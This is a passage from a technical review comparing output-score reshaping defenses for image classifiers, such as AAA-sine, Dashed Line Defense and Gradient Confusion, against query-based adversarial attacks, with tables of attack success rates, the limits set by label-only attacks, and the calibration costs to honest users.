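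minimize ⟨∇ₓf, ∇ₓf̃⟩ subject to Σₖ |p̃ₖ − pₖ| ≤ ξ

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is negative when the two slopes point in broadly opposite directions. The distortion limit ξ is 0.5. For each image, the defense proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian and the slope of the true margin with respect to the logits, ∇_z f.
2. Compute the ideal misleading slope, −JᵀJ∇_z f.
3. Search for probabilities within the distortion limit whose own slope comes as close as possible to this ideal.
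4. Rescale them to sum to 1, and put the original label back on top if it has lost first place.

The derivation's weak point is that an attacker can measure a slope only by comparing replies to different images, while the defense chooses each reply separately. Javeri and colleagues handle this by assuming that the returned logits change with the image in the same way as the true ones. The returned margin then still rises with the top class's logit and falls with the runner-up's. The defense can therefore change the slope's direction only through the remaining classes, and couldn't change it at all if there were only two classes.

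The measured angles between the true slope and the exposed one are consistent with this. For ten ImageNet images, they ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees. Because all are below 90, small steps along the exposed slope would still lower the true margin. Javeri and colleagues prove that, for small random steps, the chance of a wrong decision is at least the angle divided by 180, minus a correction that grows with the step size. At an angle of 50 degrees, the attacker would decide wrongly about 28 percent of the time, which by itself should not stop a random search.

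They also report an average angle of only 8 to 10 degrees for AAA-sine. This is hard to reconcile with its formula, which reverses the slope over about two fifths of all margins. Perhaps the measurement uses the same assumption as the derivation and doesn't capture the slope an attacker would see.

Whatever the mechanism, the defense was effective against ordinary attacks. These are the success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and 1,000 queries:

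| Attack | No defense | AAA-sine | Random scaling | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.4% | 43.4% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 32.1% | 21.1% | 14.5% |
| Bandits | 98.0% | 38.1% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

When the Square Attack succeeded against Gradient Confusion, it needed only 11 queries on average, so most successes must have come from the random starting pattern or the first few squares, and the search achieved little afterward. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer for ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 33.8 percent of images with Gradient Confusion and 26.7 percent with AAA-sine, so Gradient Confusion, the newer defense, was not always better.

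Javeri and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16, the Pendulum attack and averaging over ten queries. They ranked each defense by the attack that did better against it:

| Defense | Averaging | Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

The ranking leaves out the ordinary Square Attack, which scored 33.8 percent against Gradient Confusion, higher than either adaptive attack. An adaptive attacker can always use the ordinary attack instead, so 33.8 percent is the more appropriate figure, and it reduces Gradient Confusion's lead over random scaling from six points to at most about two. Averaging was bound to fail because Gradient Confusion gives the same reply each time a query is repeated. Dashtbani and colleagues designed the Pendulum attack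 for the waves of AAA-sine, and nobody has yet published an attack designed for Gradient Confusion.

An attacker might start with a shortcut in the ImageNet version, which saves time by optimizing only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities and rescaling the rest by a common factor. This leaves the ratios among the other 980 unchanged. It is unclear whether those ratios would help an attacker, since the top two classes are probably among the 20.

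### The adaptive tests compared

Four teams have tested adaptive attacks on these defenses, and each team was also proposing a defense of its own.

| Team | Target | Query limit | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 100 | Opposite direction, both directions |
| Fu and colleagues | Three ImageNet networks | 2,500 | Changing direction, accepting worse steps, annealing |
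| Dashtbani and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | Pendulum |
| Javeri and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1,000 | Pendulum, averaging |

On CIFAR-10, successful Pendulum attacks needed almost 3,000 queries on average, so a limit of 1,000 queries cuts most of them short. For this reason, the 40.5 percent against AAA-sine on ViT-B/16 is probably too low, and the 30.1 percent against Gradient Confusion may be as well. The original tests of AAA-sine used a limit of 100 queries, which allows only a few changes of direction.

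The settings also differ: Chen et al. and Fu et al. used intervals of 6 for AAA, while the other two teams used 4. Fu et al. ran every experiment once and used only the Square Attack, because they found the alternatives too weak to be informative. They describe simulated annealing against Dashed Line Defense as the equilibrium of a game between attacker and defender, but the game includes only the four versions of the attack they tried.

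A fairer comparison would give an outside team all three designs, the formulas, and at least 10,000 queries per image. It should include the recovered margins for Dashed Line Defense and test Gradient Confusion with an attack that makes larger changes before comparing scores.

### The limit set by label-only attacks

None of these defenses changes the label, so a label-only attack works equally well with or without them. An attacker who suspects that the scores are false can ignore them and use only the labels. Accuracy under attack with any defense that preserves the labels can therefore be no higher than the undefended network's accuracy against the best label-only attack with the same budgets.

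Chen and colleagues accept that AAA doesn't stop label-only attacks but consider those attacks too inefficient to matter. They support this with a test of RamBo, a label-only attack, on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The table sets its results beside those of the Square Attack against AAA-linear, both with 2,500 queries:

| L2 budget | Accuracy under RamBo | Accuracy under Square Attack with AAA-linear |
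|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.8% | 92.6% |
| 1.5 | 94.1% | 82.4% |
| 2.0 | 69.5% | 73.0% |
| 2.5 | 10.4% | 63.5% |

Because AAA doesn't change the predicted labels, the middle column also applies to the defended network. At a budget of 2.5, an attacker who ignores the scores reduces its accuracy to 10.4 percent rather than 63.5 percent. RamBo is also a weak choice for the smaller budgets, since HopSkipJump's median perturbation on CIFAR-10 was well below 1.5 after only 1,000 queries.

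Under the L∞ budget of 0.05 used in most of the newer tests, an attacker who sees only labels can fool an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 almost every time. The label-only DPAttack needs only about a hundred more queries on average than the Square Attack does with true scores, so reshaping the scores can add at most about that many queries in this setting. Label-only attacks are still improving. Xu and colleagues report that theirs uses queries more efficiently than 13 earlier methods under L2.

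Reshaping the scores would also add little protection to networks with standard adversarial training, because RayS, a label-only attack by Chen and Gu, lowered the accuracy of such networks almost as much as attacks that use scores.

These defenses can help more against targeted attacks, where labels are much less useful to the attacker. Chen and colleagues report that after 2,500 queries, the targeted Square Attack reduced the undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2.8 percent, compared with 91.6 percent under AAA-linear. But the adaptive tests by Fu and colleagues and by Javeri and colleagues were all untargeted, so it is uncertain how much of this protection would remain against an attacker who changes search direction.

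### The cost to honest users

Returning only labels protects a classifier as well as any defense that leaves the labels unchanged. An owner would return reshaped scores instead because customers want to know how confident the classifier is, so the scores need to remain useful to them.

The strongest case for this is AAA, which lowered the expected calibration error from 3.5 to 2.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 5.4 to 4.3 percent for a WideResNet on ImageNet. However, the undefended networks in this comparison had no calibration step, and an owner can calibrate a network without AAA by dividing its logits by a suitable temperature. Good calibration also doesn't ensure that a customer can use the scores to find doubtful images. For example, a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated if it reports 95 percent confidence for every image.

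The false margins interfere with this task. A returned margin of 1.0 limits the top probability to 73 percent, whatever the other logits are. For an image with a true margin of 5.0 and a confidence close to 99 percent, AAA-linear therefore has to compromise between returning the misleading margin and returning an accurate confidence.

Dashed Line Defense has no calibration step, and Fu and colleagues guarantee only that the margin changes by no more than τ. When two classes share nearly all the probability, true margins of 5.0 and 4.9 both correspond to a confidence of about 99 percent, but the defense returns 57 percent for the first and 99 percent for the second. If a customer has a person check every image with a returned confidence below 90 percent, about half the images with true margins between 2.2 and 6 would be checked needlessly. An image with a true margin of 1.0 would skip the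 check, because the defense raises its confidence from 73 to 92 percent. Publishing the rule would let both customers and attackers correct the scores.

Gradient Confusion changes the scores most. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes in the probabilities added up to an average of 0.58 per image, about twice the 0.28 for AAA-sine. A total of 0.58 could mean that confidence drops from 95 to 66 percent and other classes gain the difference. The average is above the nominal limit of 0.5, probably because the defense rescales the probabilities after the optimization. The total change was at least 0.07 for every image. Computing the Jacobian added about 15 percent to the running time.

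Returning only labels may be better than reshaping the scores when customers use confidence to decide which images need a second look, because reshaped scores could mislead them. Reshaping makes more sense when customers need only rough confidence values and the likely attackers run published score-based attacks without modifying them.
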